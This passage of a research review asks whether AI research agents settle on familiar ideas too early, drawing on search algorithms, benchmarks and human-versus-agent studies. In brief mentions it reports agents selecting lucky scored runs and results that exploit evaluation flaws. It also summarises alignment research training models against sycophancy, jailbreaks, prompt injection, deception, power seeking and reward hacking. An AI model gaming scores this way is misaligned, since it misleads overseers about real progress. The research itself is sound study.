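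When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days. This makes it less likely that one model or set-up was responsible. Two projects are still a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to hand in a paper whatever they found, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The co-authors disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon a conclusion.

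Choosing also appears to be the weaker step in political economy. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also mention a broader analysis which found that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. If that is right, the weakness in choosing may be temporary.

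### Caution after bold failures

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) provides the longest record of one agent's choices. Over ten weeks, the agent ran about 100 experiments to improve an unusual type of image classifier. After each experiment, it kept the change if accuracy rose and reversed it otherwise.

The agent's first accepted idea produced about 80% of the total gain of 27 percentage points on the first image benchmark. Progress soon slowed. Later in the first phase, only six of 29 consecutive experiments helped, by an average of 0.17 points each. The agent still had plenty of ideas, but it did not recognise that the kind of idea it was trying had stopped working.

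Whenever a clearly bold experiment failed, the agent returned to small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. Near the end of the project, it repeatedly wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on its current design. Five such variations failed in a row. The agent's failure to follow its own advice suggests that reminders alone, like the hourly questions in AGENT4SCI, may not help much.

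Safdar and Saadeldin blame the procedure for most of this caution. Their keep-or-reverse rule is hill climbing, so any agent that follows it will look greedy. When they gave the agent access to research papers and encouraged it to change the code, the share of experiments that altered the code rose from 5% to 76%, with no change to the model. The agent's retreat after bold failures is harder to blame on the procedure, which did not require it.

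However, more ambitious proposals did not lead to larger gains. The share of successful experiments was 36% before the change and 38% after it, and the average successful experiment added less than 0.2 points. In the last phase, on a much larger set of images, the researchers listed five directions to explore. The agent tried versions of all five, but only two of its 18 experiments improved the result, by 0.26 points in total. Because this was a single run without a human comparison, it is unclear whether the agent handled those directions badly or they could not have improved the result much.

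## Whether search methods built for exploration help

If an agent settles on one idea too early, the model may be unable to produce better ones, or the search procedure may be discarding them. Changing the procedure while keeping the same model can show which is the cause. *Don't gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) defines two ceilings. The *generator ceiling* is the highest score the model could reach if its prompt contained the most helpful possible context. The *system ceiling* is the highest score it can reach with the prompts that a particular search procedure builds. A better procedure can raise the system ceiling, but never above the generator ceiling. Neither ceiling can be observed directly, but if very different procedures all lead to the same score, the model is probably the limit.

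### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Specialists in evolutionary algorithms built procedures for exploration long before language models could write programs. The most radical is novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008. It ignores the score and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. A candidate's novelty is the average distance between its behaviour and the k most similar behaviours so far:

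ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those k behaviours, taken from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm changed the small neural network that steered the robot. In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends came close to the exit, so rewarding robots for finishing near the exit drew the search into them. Novelty search instead rewarded robots only for stopping somewhere new. Apart from the reward, both searches used the same algorithm and settings.

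| What the search rewarded | Runs that solved the easier maze | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, rewarding progress worked no better than choosing parents at random.

Novelty search succeeded partly because the walls limited where a robot could end up. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could earn novelty by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and a search that rewarded progress solved it in 2. Novelty search also did worse, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs, when it recorded only a robot's distance from the exit and so treated robots in quite different places as identical. A coarse description of behaviour did much less harm. With the maze divided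 into just 16 squares, novelty search still found the exit but needed about three times as many evaluations.

The space of programs is more like the maze without walls, because a language model can always write another program that is different but useless. Novelty search also needs many evaluations, averaging about 35,000 in successful runs on the hard maze. If each evaluation were a five-minute training experiment, that many would take four months on one processor.

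### Keeping the best of every kind

MAP-Elites takes account of the score, but makes each solution compete only with others of the same kind. The user first chooses some features that distinguish solutions and divides the range of each feature into intervals, which produces a grid. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, then give these steps:

1. Create some random solutions and measure the score and features of each.
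2. Put each solution in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep only the best.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a modified copy of its solution.
4. Measure the copy, and put it in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 3.

Suppose the solutions are kernels, and the features are the design principle (padding or blocks) and memory use. The speeds in this table are invented, and each row shows the grid after the new kernel arrives.

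| New kernel | Its speed | Padding, low memory | Padding, high memory | Blocks, low memory | Blocks, high memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 60 | 75 | empty | empty |
| Blocks, high memory | 40 | 60 | 75 | empty | 40 |
| Padding, high memory | 70 | 60 | 75 | empty | 40 |
| Blocks, high memory | 55 | 60 | 75 | empty | 55 |
| Blocks, low memory | 80 | 60 | 75 | 80 | 55 |

Hill climbing would reject the first blocks kernel, because 40 is less than 75. MAP-Elites keeps it because its cell is empty, and then has a one in three chance of choosing it as the next parent. After two improvements, the fastest kernel in the grid is one that uses the blocks principle. The language models that Ran and colleagues tested often abandoned a new principle after a weak first kernel, which this method prevents.

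The protection depends on which features the grid records. If it recorded only memory use, the first blocks kernel would share a cell with the padding kernel that scores 75, and MAP-Elites would discard the blocks kernel. If it recorded something irrelevant, such as the length of variable names, the cells would fill with copies of one method. Adding features to be safe makes the grid much harder to fill, since six features with ten levels each make a million cells. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. They also argue that the best solutions in different cells probably have much in common and occupy a small part of the search space. A grid full of different behaviours may therefore contain few candidates that are far apart in that space.

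Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns of eight pixels. Over 20 runs, it found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for the highest score, although the researchers describe their data as preliminary. They also traced the ancestry of some networks and found that most parents came from nearby cells, but over many generations the lineages often crossed much of the grid. Lineages could travel this far because the grid preserved intermediate solutions that a greedy search would have discarded.

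### Which program to edit, and how

A language model brings knowledge to each change, so it may need exploration methods less. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested this by separating an agent's search policy from its operators. The search policy decides which earlier program to work on next, and the operators are the instructions with which the model drafts, debugs, improves or combines programs. They ran agents on 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, and counted how often an agent's result would have earned a medal. Each run lasted 24 hours, and the main model was DeepSeek R1.

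The best combination raised the medal rate from 39.6%, for an earlier greedy agent called AIDE, to 47.7%. Most of this improvement came from new operators rather than the search policy. With AIDE's operators, tree search and evolution did no better than greedy search, even when Toledo and colleagues varied how strongly the tree search favoured neglected branches. With the new operators, greedy search alone reached 45.5%, about six of the eight points gained, and tree search added the other two.

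Two of the changes to the operators were meant to aid exploration. The new instructions asked for simple solutions at first and more complex ones after several attempts from the same program. They also showed the model only the other attempts from that program, to encourage it to try something different. Exploration prompted by instructions and context can therefore help even if the rule for choosing programs is greedy.

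The agents also did not always submit their best program. They chose the one with the highest validation score, but choosing the one with the highest test score would have raised medal rates by another 9 to 12 points, more than the whole gain from the new operators and tree search. A program earns a medal for its score, whether or not it uses a new principle, so the study does not show how far the agents moved from standard methods.

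A follow-up, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), showed that unreliable scores had made the comparison harder to interpret. In the earlier set-up, agents measured their own progress on changing subsets of the data, so some poor programs survived by luck. *AIRA2* fixed the subsets and hid the answers from the agents. It ran an evolutionary search with eight agents in parallel on 30 competitions and measured the percentage of human entrants that the result would have beaten.

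| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, Gemini 3.0 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without evolution | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Without fixed, hidden evaluation | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Full system, Gemini 3.1 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Evolution added nearly 11 points after 72 hours over a version in which each agent started from scratch after every submission and remembered nothing. This compares building on earlier programs with restarting, so it does not show that wide exploration beats greedy search. The evolutionary search also strongly favours the best programs. In a population of ten, it picks the top program as a parent 45% of the time and the second best 27%. The result is at least as much evidence that improvements accumulate as that wide exploration helps. Reliable scores helped even more than evolution did.

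Many studies don't even compare their method with restarts. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve recommendation and ranking software by evolving their code or settings. None of the studies gave random search or restarts the same budget, so the reported gains may come simply from making many attempts. Conclusions about exploration can also change with the choice of tasks and agents. In October 2025, Zou and colleagues reported that agents with more varied proposals did better on the eight tasks of the first FML-bench. They found no such link on the 18 tasks of the 2026 version.

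### No best combination

Ellis and Castro varied both the model and the search procedure in more than 760 runs on three programming-contest problems. They used 12 models or combinations of models and allowed 60 rounds of proposals per run. Besides a greedy procedure, they tested AdaEvolve, which evolves several populations and reacts when progress stalls, and EvoX, which also revises its own search strategy during the run.

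The first problem was to pack up to 10,000 small shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. With greedy search, Claude Opus 4.6 had a median score of 21.5 out of 100. EvoX raised this by 46 points, while AdaEvolve lowered it by 5. GPT-5.4 had a median of 28.7 with greedy search but scored zero in 8 of 11 runs with AdaEvolve. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, finished near 44 with all three search methods. Greedy search clearly limited Opus's score, but GPT-OSS-20B's score was probably limited by the model itself.

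The ranking changed again on the second problem, which was to choose the most valuable load within limits on weight and volume. Most combinations found the best answer, but at different speeds. AdaEvolve cut the median number of rounds from 39 to 12 for Opus but raised it from 2 to 24 for GPT-5.4.

On the third problem, every run scored zero. The task was to visit every open square of a grid using a sequence of moves that reads the same backwards. The models wrote more than 120,000 programs, many of them sensible, but the evaluator gave no credit for a path that broke any rule. No search procedure can improve on a previous attempt if all attempts have the same score. Ellis and Castro suggest giving partial credit but did not test it.

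Choosing the right components improved results by 13% to 67%, but the right choice differed between models and between problems, so no single procedure was best for all of them. The packing scores clustered at separate levels, such as 44 and 72. A jump from one level to another may well reflect a new principle, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

### Who decides when to explore

Bayesian optimisation makes the decision to explore with a formula. One common version gives each untried point x the value

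U(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and κ sets the importance of exploring. Suppose κ is 2. A point close to the best so far, with a predicted score of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.01, gets a value of 0.82. A point in a neglected region, with a prediction of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.10, gets 0.90, so the method tries it first. If the result is poor, both the prediction and the uncertainty fall, and the search moves elsewhere.

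Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, gave this decision to a language model instead. One agent set the balance between refining the best point and three kinds of exploration, and a second proposed a point that fit that balance. Both used Llama 3.3 70B, and each run had 30 trials. The pair was steadier than a single agent that did both jobs. It was competitive with Bayesian optimisation, and sometimes better, at tuning the settings of a machine-learning model.

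On a smooth test function with a narrow, curved valley, the pair did worse than Bayesian optimisation. The first agent mistook slow but correct progress for stagnation and switched to exploration. Other agents make the opposite mistake and refine an idea for too long, so agents seem to lack a reliable way to tell when a direction is exhausted. The experiment cannot show whether the pair would find new principles, because its candidates were only lists of numbers.

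*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) used a language model to improve the design of an image-recognition network. When the model could rewrite the design freely, progress soon stalled. When the software restricted the model to set types of change and did most of the planning, progress was slower at first but eventually went further. Adding Thompson sampling, a statistical rule for choosing among the options, sped up progress late in the run, once the rule had enough results to learn from. The rule draws a random value from each option's range of plausible results and tries the option with the highest draw. Options with little evidence have wide ranges, so they sometimes get chosen. The experiment was noisy, but it suggests that the model's preferences had been restricting the search. Centaur, which leaves the search state to CMA-ES, benefits from a similar division of labour. In both cases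 the evidence is a higher score, and the network designs came from combinations of set operations.

Splitting the work among several agents does not necessarily help. *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* found that coordination between agents hurt as often as it helped, and that repeated feedback contributed more than a complex design.

The system can also learn during the search. *GAE* (2026) points out that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep the model's weights fixed and rely on varied prompts for exploration, and proposes reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning addresses the cause that Redko and colleagues identified. MCCE also trains a model during its runs. In the molecule experiments, it collapsed less often than the other set-ups but still fell short of the reference on average.

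### Managing ideas instead of programs

In a search over programs, a bad idea can be hard to tell from a bad implementation. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Its system maintains a pool of ideas in plain language, and a language model groups them into broad directions and ranks the directions and the ideas within them. For each experiment, the system chooses either a leading direction or an underexplored one, then chooses a leading or underexplored idea within it. A separate agent writes and tests the program.

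An auditor then checks whether the program implements the idea. If it does not, the system rewrites the description to match what the agent built, so that the original idea is not judged by a result it did not produce. The auditor also discards results that exploit flaws in the evaluation. But it cannot tell whether a good idea performed poorly because its first implementation was faithful but clumsy.

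Choi and colleagues argue that covering more directions matters most when many look plausible but few are competitive. Suppose there are 20 plausible directions and an agent tries five at random instead of two. If only two of the 20 are competitive, its chance of trying at least one of them rises from 19% to 45%. If ten are competitive, the chance rises from 76% to 98%, so two attempts would probably have been enough. This is close to the distinction between sparse and dense opportunities in FML-bench, where an agent that widened its search after stalling did well.

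On tasks to speed up software, AIM scored 67.0% on average, 1.6 points more than the strongest competing system, which also searched over ideas. On longer tasks in model development and graphics-processor programming, it scored 55.8%, a lead of 4.9 points. It also reached its competitor's best score up to 3.1 times faster. These are modest gains from ten tasks with three runs each. AIM's records show when the best result starts coming from a different direction, which most score-based studies do not. But a language model defines the directions, and a direction that is new to the run may be a standard method that any specialist knows.

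### An agent that rewrites its own search

An agent can also try to improve the search procedure itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built at the company Weco AI. In AIDE², one agent rewrites the code of another, including the rules the second agent uses to choose programs and manage its memory. AIDE² then tests the rewritten agent on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget, and keeps the new version only if it gets the highest grade so far on hidden data. AIDE² therefore uses hill climbing to improve a search method.

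In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The agents under test all used Gemini 3 Flash, so the gain came from the code around the model. AGENT4SCI's added instructions had also improved results without a change of model, but people wrote those instructions. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four other benchmarks, including FML-bench. Two further runs of the whole process produced only two and four accepted rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues could not establish whether an improved agent was better than the engineers' agent at making further rewrites.

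The most relevant result came from improving the numerical core of a weather-forecasting model, a task unlike any that AIDE² had used for selection. Two of the rewritten agents found the same family of changes in all three runs, with almost identical gains. The original agent and the engineers' agent reached a comparable solution in at most one run. At least on this task, better search code seems to have helped agents reliably find a good solution that was otherwise hard to find. The changes may have been familiar to forecasting specialists, and agents that always find the same family of changes could still be missing a better one.

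## Whether human researchers search more widely

Many of the tests so far compare agents' results with a high standard, such as the best known molecule or an expert's kernel. An agent's narrow search matters less in practice if human researchers search just as narrowly.

### People on rugged landscapes

Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, used the NK model to create problems of varying ruggedness for people to solve in a laboratory. People stayed close to their current solution after a success and gradually tried more distant ones after failures. Ruggedness affected how far they searched only indirectly, by changing how often they succeeded or failed.

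Simple hill climbing doesn't react to failure this way, but AdaptiveSearch comes closer to the human pattern because it widens its search after a stall. The agent that spent ten weeks on image classifiers did almost the opposite, returning to small changes whenever a bold one failed.

Widening the search after a few failures can mean missing improvements nearby. Billinger and colleagues found that people explored too much because they stopped looking for local improvements too early. Suppose two of the ten neighbours of a ten-bit string are better than the string itself. Someone who tries three neighbours at random and then moves on will miss both improvements 47% of the time (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8). Unlike the people in this experiment, an agent in AGENT4SCI searched too narrowly, spending 60 hours on learning rates.

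People are guided by more than recent success or failure, although *Cognitive microfoundations of search* notes that simulation studies have assumed otherwise. Vuculescu (2017), in *Searching far away from the lamp-post*, gave people a rugged problem with patterns they could detect. As they learned about its structure, they began to make distant moves based on that knowledge, as well as small steps and random jumps. People can therefore change how they search during a task, and Redko and colleagues consider the inability to do so a weakness of models with fixed weights. But neither experiment included a language model, and both left out the expertise researchers bring to their own field.

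### How often scientists try something new

The scientific literature shows what researchers do when their careers depend on the result. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013; final version 2015) analysed about 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry and treated two chemicals as linked if the same article dealt with both. An article could repeat a known link, make a new link between known chemicals, or "jump" by introducing a chemical new to the literature.

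| Type of link | Share of links, 1983–2008 | Average citations for papers of this type | Chance of success needed to match repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known link | 85.8% | 8.38 | – |
| New link between known chemicals | 12.4% | 11.00 | 0.76 times as high |
| Jump to a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 0.65 times as high |

These shares hardly changed over 25 years, even though the number of untried links between known chemicals rose from 22 for every known link in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Many untried links are surely worthless, but Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were not taking full advantage of the rest.

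The last column of the table helps explain why. If a project on a known link leads to a publication 80% of the time, a project on a new chemical needs a 52% chance of publication to earn as many citations on average. Foster and colleagues think the real chance is probably lower, which would make repetition the better choice for someone who wants citations. Winners of major prizes took risks more often than other scientists, which suggests some researchers gamble for exceptional recognition.

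Failed projects don't result in papers, so scientists may try new links more often than these figures show. The figures also cover topics rather than methods, and a study of two familiar chemicals can use an entirely new principle. Still, most published work in this field evidently stays close to earlier work.

Scientists and agents may be cautious for different reasons. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) notes that pressure to publish often pushes young researchers towards incremental experiments. Evans suggests rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs did, or funding people rather than projects so that they can spread their risks. An agent has no career to protect, and its designers can quickly change its instructions, though the skill documents in AGENT4SCI reduced its caution without eliminating it.

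A community can also search widely even when each member's search is mostly local. If 10,000 scientists each devote 2% of their projects to jumps, somebody is always trying something unusual, and the rest can build on whatever works. Ten thousand copies of one language model could do the same only if they tried different unusual ideas.

### From eight-hour tasks to longer ones

The best-known early comparison of people and agents is *RE-Bench*, which METR introduced in 2024. It has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. About a quarter of these matched or beat a strong reference solution. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

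This result fits the idea that agents stall while people keep improving, but no expert worked on a task for 32 hours: the time was split into separate attempts, and only the best one counted. Some of the human lead may therefore have arisen because different people's attempts varied more than repeated runs of one model did.

The agents of 2024 are long out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's later run logs, gives pass rates of 1% for o1-preview, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. The page does not give the pass mark, and pass rates do not show whether people still gain more than agents from extra time. Comparisons over longer periods are rare. METR acknowledged in February 2026 that most tasks in its original measurements took people eight hours or less. In April it reported that agents could complete some coding tasks that would take a person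 weeks, but a long task does not necessarily require finding a distant solution.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) provides a newer comparison, between people and an automated system building AI agents for businesses. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Claude Opus 4.8 as an assistant. The automated system ran on the same model. The stronger person beat the system on most tasks, and on three tasks both people did at least as well as the system.

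This result favours people less than it seems to, because the benchmark compares the better of two people with the average of three automated builds. If people and the system were equally good and their scores varied in the same way, the better person would still score higher about 70% of the time. However, the average leaves out failed builds, which favours the system. *AppSci-Bench* concludes that neither side is consistently ahead. The people also had the same model to help them, so the comparison measures what a person adds to the model rather than how people search alone.

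### Nine agents and two researchers

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, compared people and agents on a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. The task was to train a strong model using only the unreliable answers of a weaker one. The score is

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

where w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after this training, and c is its accuracy when it trains on correct answers. If w is 60% and c is 80%, for instance, a method that reaches 64.6% scores 0.23.

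Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. The agents also succeeded with ideas that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues describe one method, which scored 0.75, as "alien". It kept only the training examples whose weak labels fitted how the strong model grouped similar texts.

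The agents needed help to search this widely. When they chose their own directions, they quickly converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model train on its own answers. In the more successful set-up, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. Anthropic's examples include using tools for studying a model's internal workings and changing the weight of different training examples. These agents progressed faster, reached a higher final score and kept their ideas more varied. Each set-up had only one team, though, so some of the difference could be chance.

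The human score is a weak baseline for comparing how widely humans and agents search, because the two researchers tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some selected lucky runs. When Wen and colleagues tried the best method on mathematics and programming problems, it still worked, but another successful method failed on programming. A third method brought no clear gain with a production-scale Claude model, though they suspect their own implementation was at fault.

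### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which agents worked on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models. These included sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing).

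Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They began with a literature survey prepared by other agents. Each agent then repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and shared the score with the others. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

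Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each, the score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards improvement on every benchmark and is zero if any share is zero. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40.

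Across the ten failures, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for every failure and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results make it unlikely that the agents merely exploited quirks of the visible benchmarks.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their ideas covered seven of the ten.

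| Failure | Human ideas | Hours until agents passed the best human idea | Gap closed by agents' best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 14.5 | 67% |
| Deception | 6 | 9.7 | 82% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 7.4 | 26% |
| Social bias | 4 | 6.7 | 60% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 3.5 | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0.0 | 96% |

The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, however, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average.

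### The same methods again and again

The agents reached these scores with a narrow range of methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the literature. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 proposals in all and found that the agents usually settled on the approach that dominated the literature. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, however, they switched to preference optimisation once it did better than their original approach.

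Breadth also had no clear connection with success. The variety of methods stayed roughly level or fell slightly during the runs, while scores kept rising. This supports the view that local improvement can be enough, but it does not show what a much wider search would have found, because none of the runs stayed wide.

Chen and colleagues tried to widen the search with human ideas. In 30 new runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea, which they had to implement faithfully before changing or abandoning it. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues also gave each of a team's five agents a different human idea. At first, such a team used the equivalent of 3.7 equally common families of methods, compared with 2.8 for a team that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. Later in the runs,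 every type of team used the equivalent of about 1.3 families, and the unguided teams had slightly higher scores.

The opposite happened in April, when different starting directions helped. This may be because the variety lasted in April but vanished almost at once in August. The model and the problem had also changed, and a vague direction leaves an agent more freedom than a finished proposal. The human ideas on jailbreaks were also not very good starting points, since the best closed only 10% of the gap. Ran and colleagues' hints worked better on molecules, but those came from a known solution.

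A novelty filter had a stronger effect. In two further experiments, agents could test a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently surprising in light of earlier research. These are the novelty ratings of the best methods, out of 100:

| Failure | Human idea | Agents without filter | Agents with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36 | 39 | 64 |
| Power seeking | 41 | 42 | 66 |

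With the filter, the agents' benchmark scores were higher on sycophancy and about the same on power seeking. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour. The novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking, but on sycophancy it did worse and barely improved on the untrained model. A more surprising method can therefore work much better, but surprise alone is a poor predictor of which methods will.

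The ratings also bear directly on whether people search more widely, and they show almost no difference between people and unfiltered agents. However, they cover only two failures, and all came from Claude models, so they may not reflect the kinds of originality that human specialists value.

### How much the human comparison shows

The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from every experiment, so Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison. Most good research ideas need revision, and the first version of an agent's method was usually far from its best too. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the participants may not have been the strongest people in the field.

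The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The best of seven human ideas, each averaged over three training runs, would be only about 2 points too high. This effect is too small to explain a gap as large as the one on jailbreaks (10% versus 67%), but it could matter when results are closer.

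The size of the agents' advantage also depends heavily on which methods are compared. On deception, Anthropic reports that the best method from each of several agent runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' ideas, all counted, closed 20% on average. When Anthropic compares the best method from each side, the agents' advantage is only 20%.

Human researchers also did part of the agents' searching. They wrote the papers that most of the methods came from, and in a single test on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the agents' result from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues also chose the benchmarks. When agents worked on only one prompt injection benchmark, they closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but their method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third. The study provides little evidence about alignment problems that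 have no benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also compared an agent with a full human-designed process. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap on Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But the agent was optimising for this audit of ten failures, while Anthropic's training had to serve many other purposes.

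### What a fair test would need

A fair test would let people and agents revise their ideas over the same period, with the same literature, computing power and number of scored attempts. It would record results at several points, because whether people or agents led on RE-Bench depended on the time allowed. It would then run the best methods from each side on new tests, to remove the advantage of a lucky score.

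A test of breadth would need many people and many agent runs, all working independently. Experts who did not know the source of each idea could group the ideas by principle, under rules fixed in advance. If 20 people produced ten principles and 20 runs produced two, people would have searched more widely even if the agents scored higher. The problem should also have a much better solution that neither the people nor the agents had seen. InnovationEval uses a published human invention for this purpose, but it has no record of the people who looked for such a method and failed.

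Human researchers and agents can reasonably be compared at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of attempts. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics processors. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than eight hours of one researcher's time. A test with equal attempts would show who searches better, but a laboratory might still prefer the weaker searcher if the same money bought many more attempts.

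## What limited global search would mean for automated research

A laboratory can work through its existing ideas quickly when each attempt takes few resources. If AI agents work through existing ideas much faster than people but seldom find new approaches, the benefit depends on how soon the existing approaches run out.

### A model of successive approaches

This model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a field works with one approach at a time, such as a basic design for batteries or a way of training language models. An approach is a principle that a whole field shares. Each can yield one unit of progress, and after t years researchers have obtained

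1 − e^(−rt)

units, where r is how fast they find and develop the improvements that the approach allows. Progress is quick at first and slows as the easy improvements run out. After five years, a new approach replaces the old one and offers another unit.

Now suppose that agents raise r from 0.5 to 5 a year without affecting when new approaches arrive.

| Year of the approach | Progress at r = 0.5 | Progress at r = 5 |
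|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.239 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.053 | 0.000 |
| All five years | 0.918 | 1.000 |

Progress in the first year rises from 0.39 to 0.99, but progress over the whole period rises only from 0.92 to about 1, an increase of 9%. The agents do in one year what would have taken people ten, and then have almost nothing left to improve until the next approach arrives. The field cannot gain more than one unit every five years, however high r is.

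The apparent effect of AI therefore depends on when someone measures it, because agents would make progress 2.5 times as fast in the first year and almost none in the second.

The small long-term gain also depends on how thoroughly people were already using each approach. At r = 0.5, they get 92% of an approach's value before the next one arrives. At r = 0.1, they would get only 39%, and a tenfold speed-up would raise this to 99%. Faster local search therefore helps a lot in a field where people leave much of the value of most approaches unused. Some software seems to be like this, since an agent found dozens of small optimisations in Shopify's template engine after two decades of use.

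### How local work could bring new approaches

The model's weakest assumption is that agents do nothing to speed up the arrival of the next approach. Turning a new idea into a working approach takes a lot of ordinary programming and testing. Suppose this work takes four of the five years and agents do it ten times as fast, but they cannot speed up the thinking that takes the remaining year. The wait for a new approach then falls to 1.4 years, and average progress rises from 0.18 units a year to 0.71. If the ordinary work takes one of the five years instead, the wait falls to 4.1 years and progress rises by only a third.

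Agents may also free people to look for new approaches. Researchers who now spend a fifth of their time on this might spend four fifths once agents take over their other work. They would probably not find an approach four times as soon, because people often pursue the same leads. If the extra effort halved the wait for a new approach, progress would average 0.4 units a year, a little over twice the original rate.

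Faster work could also increase the yield of each approach by making it practical to try improvements that were once too laborious. If every approach yielded two units instead of one, progress would again average 0.4 units a year. The long-term rate alone would therefore not show whether agents had doubled the yield or halved the wait between approaches.

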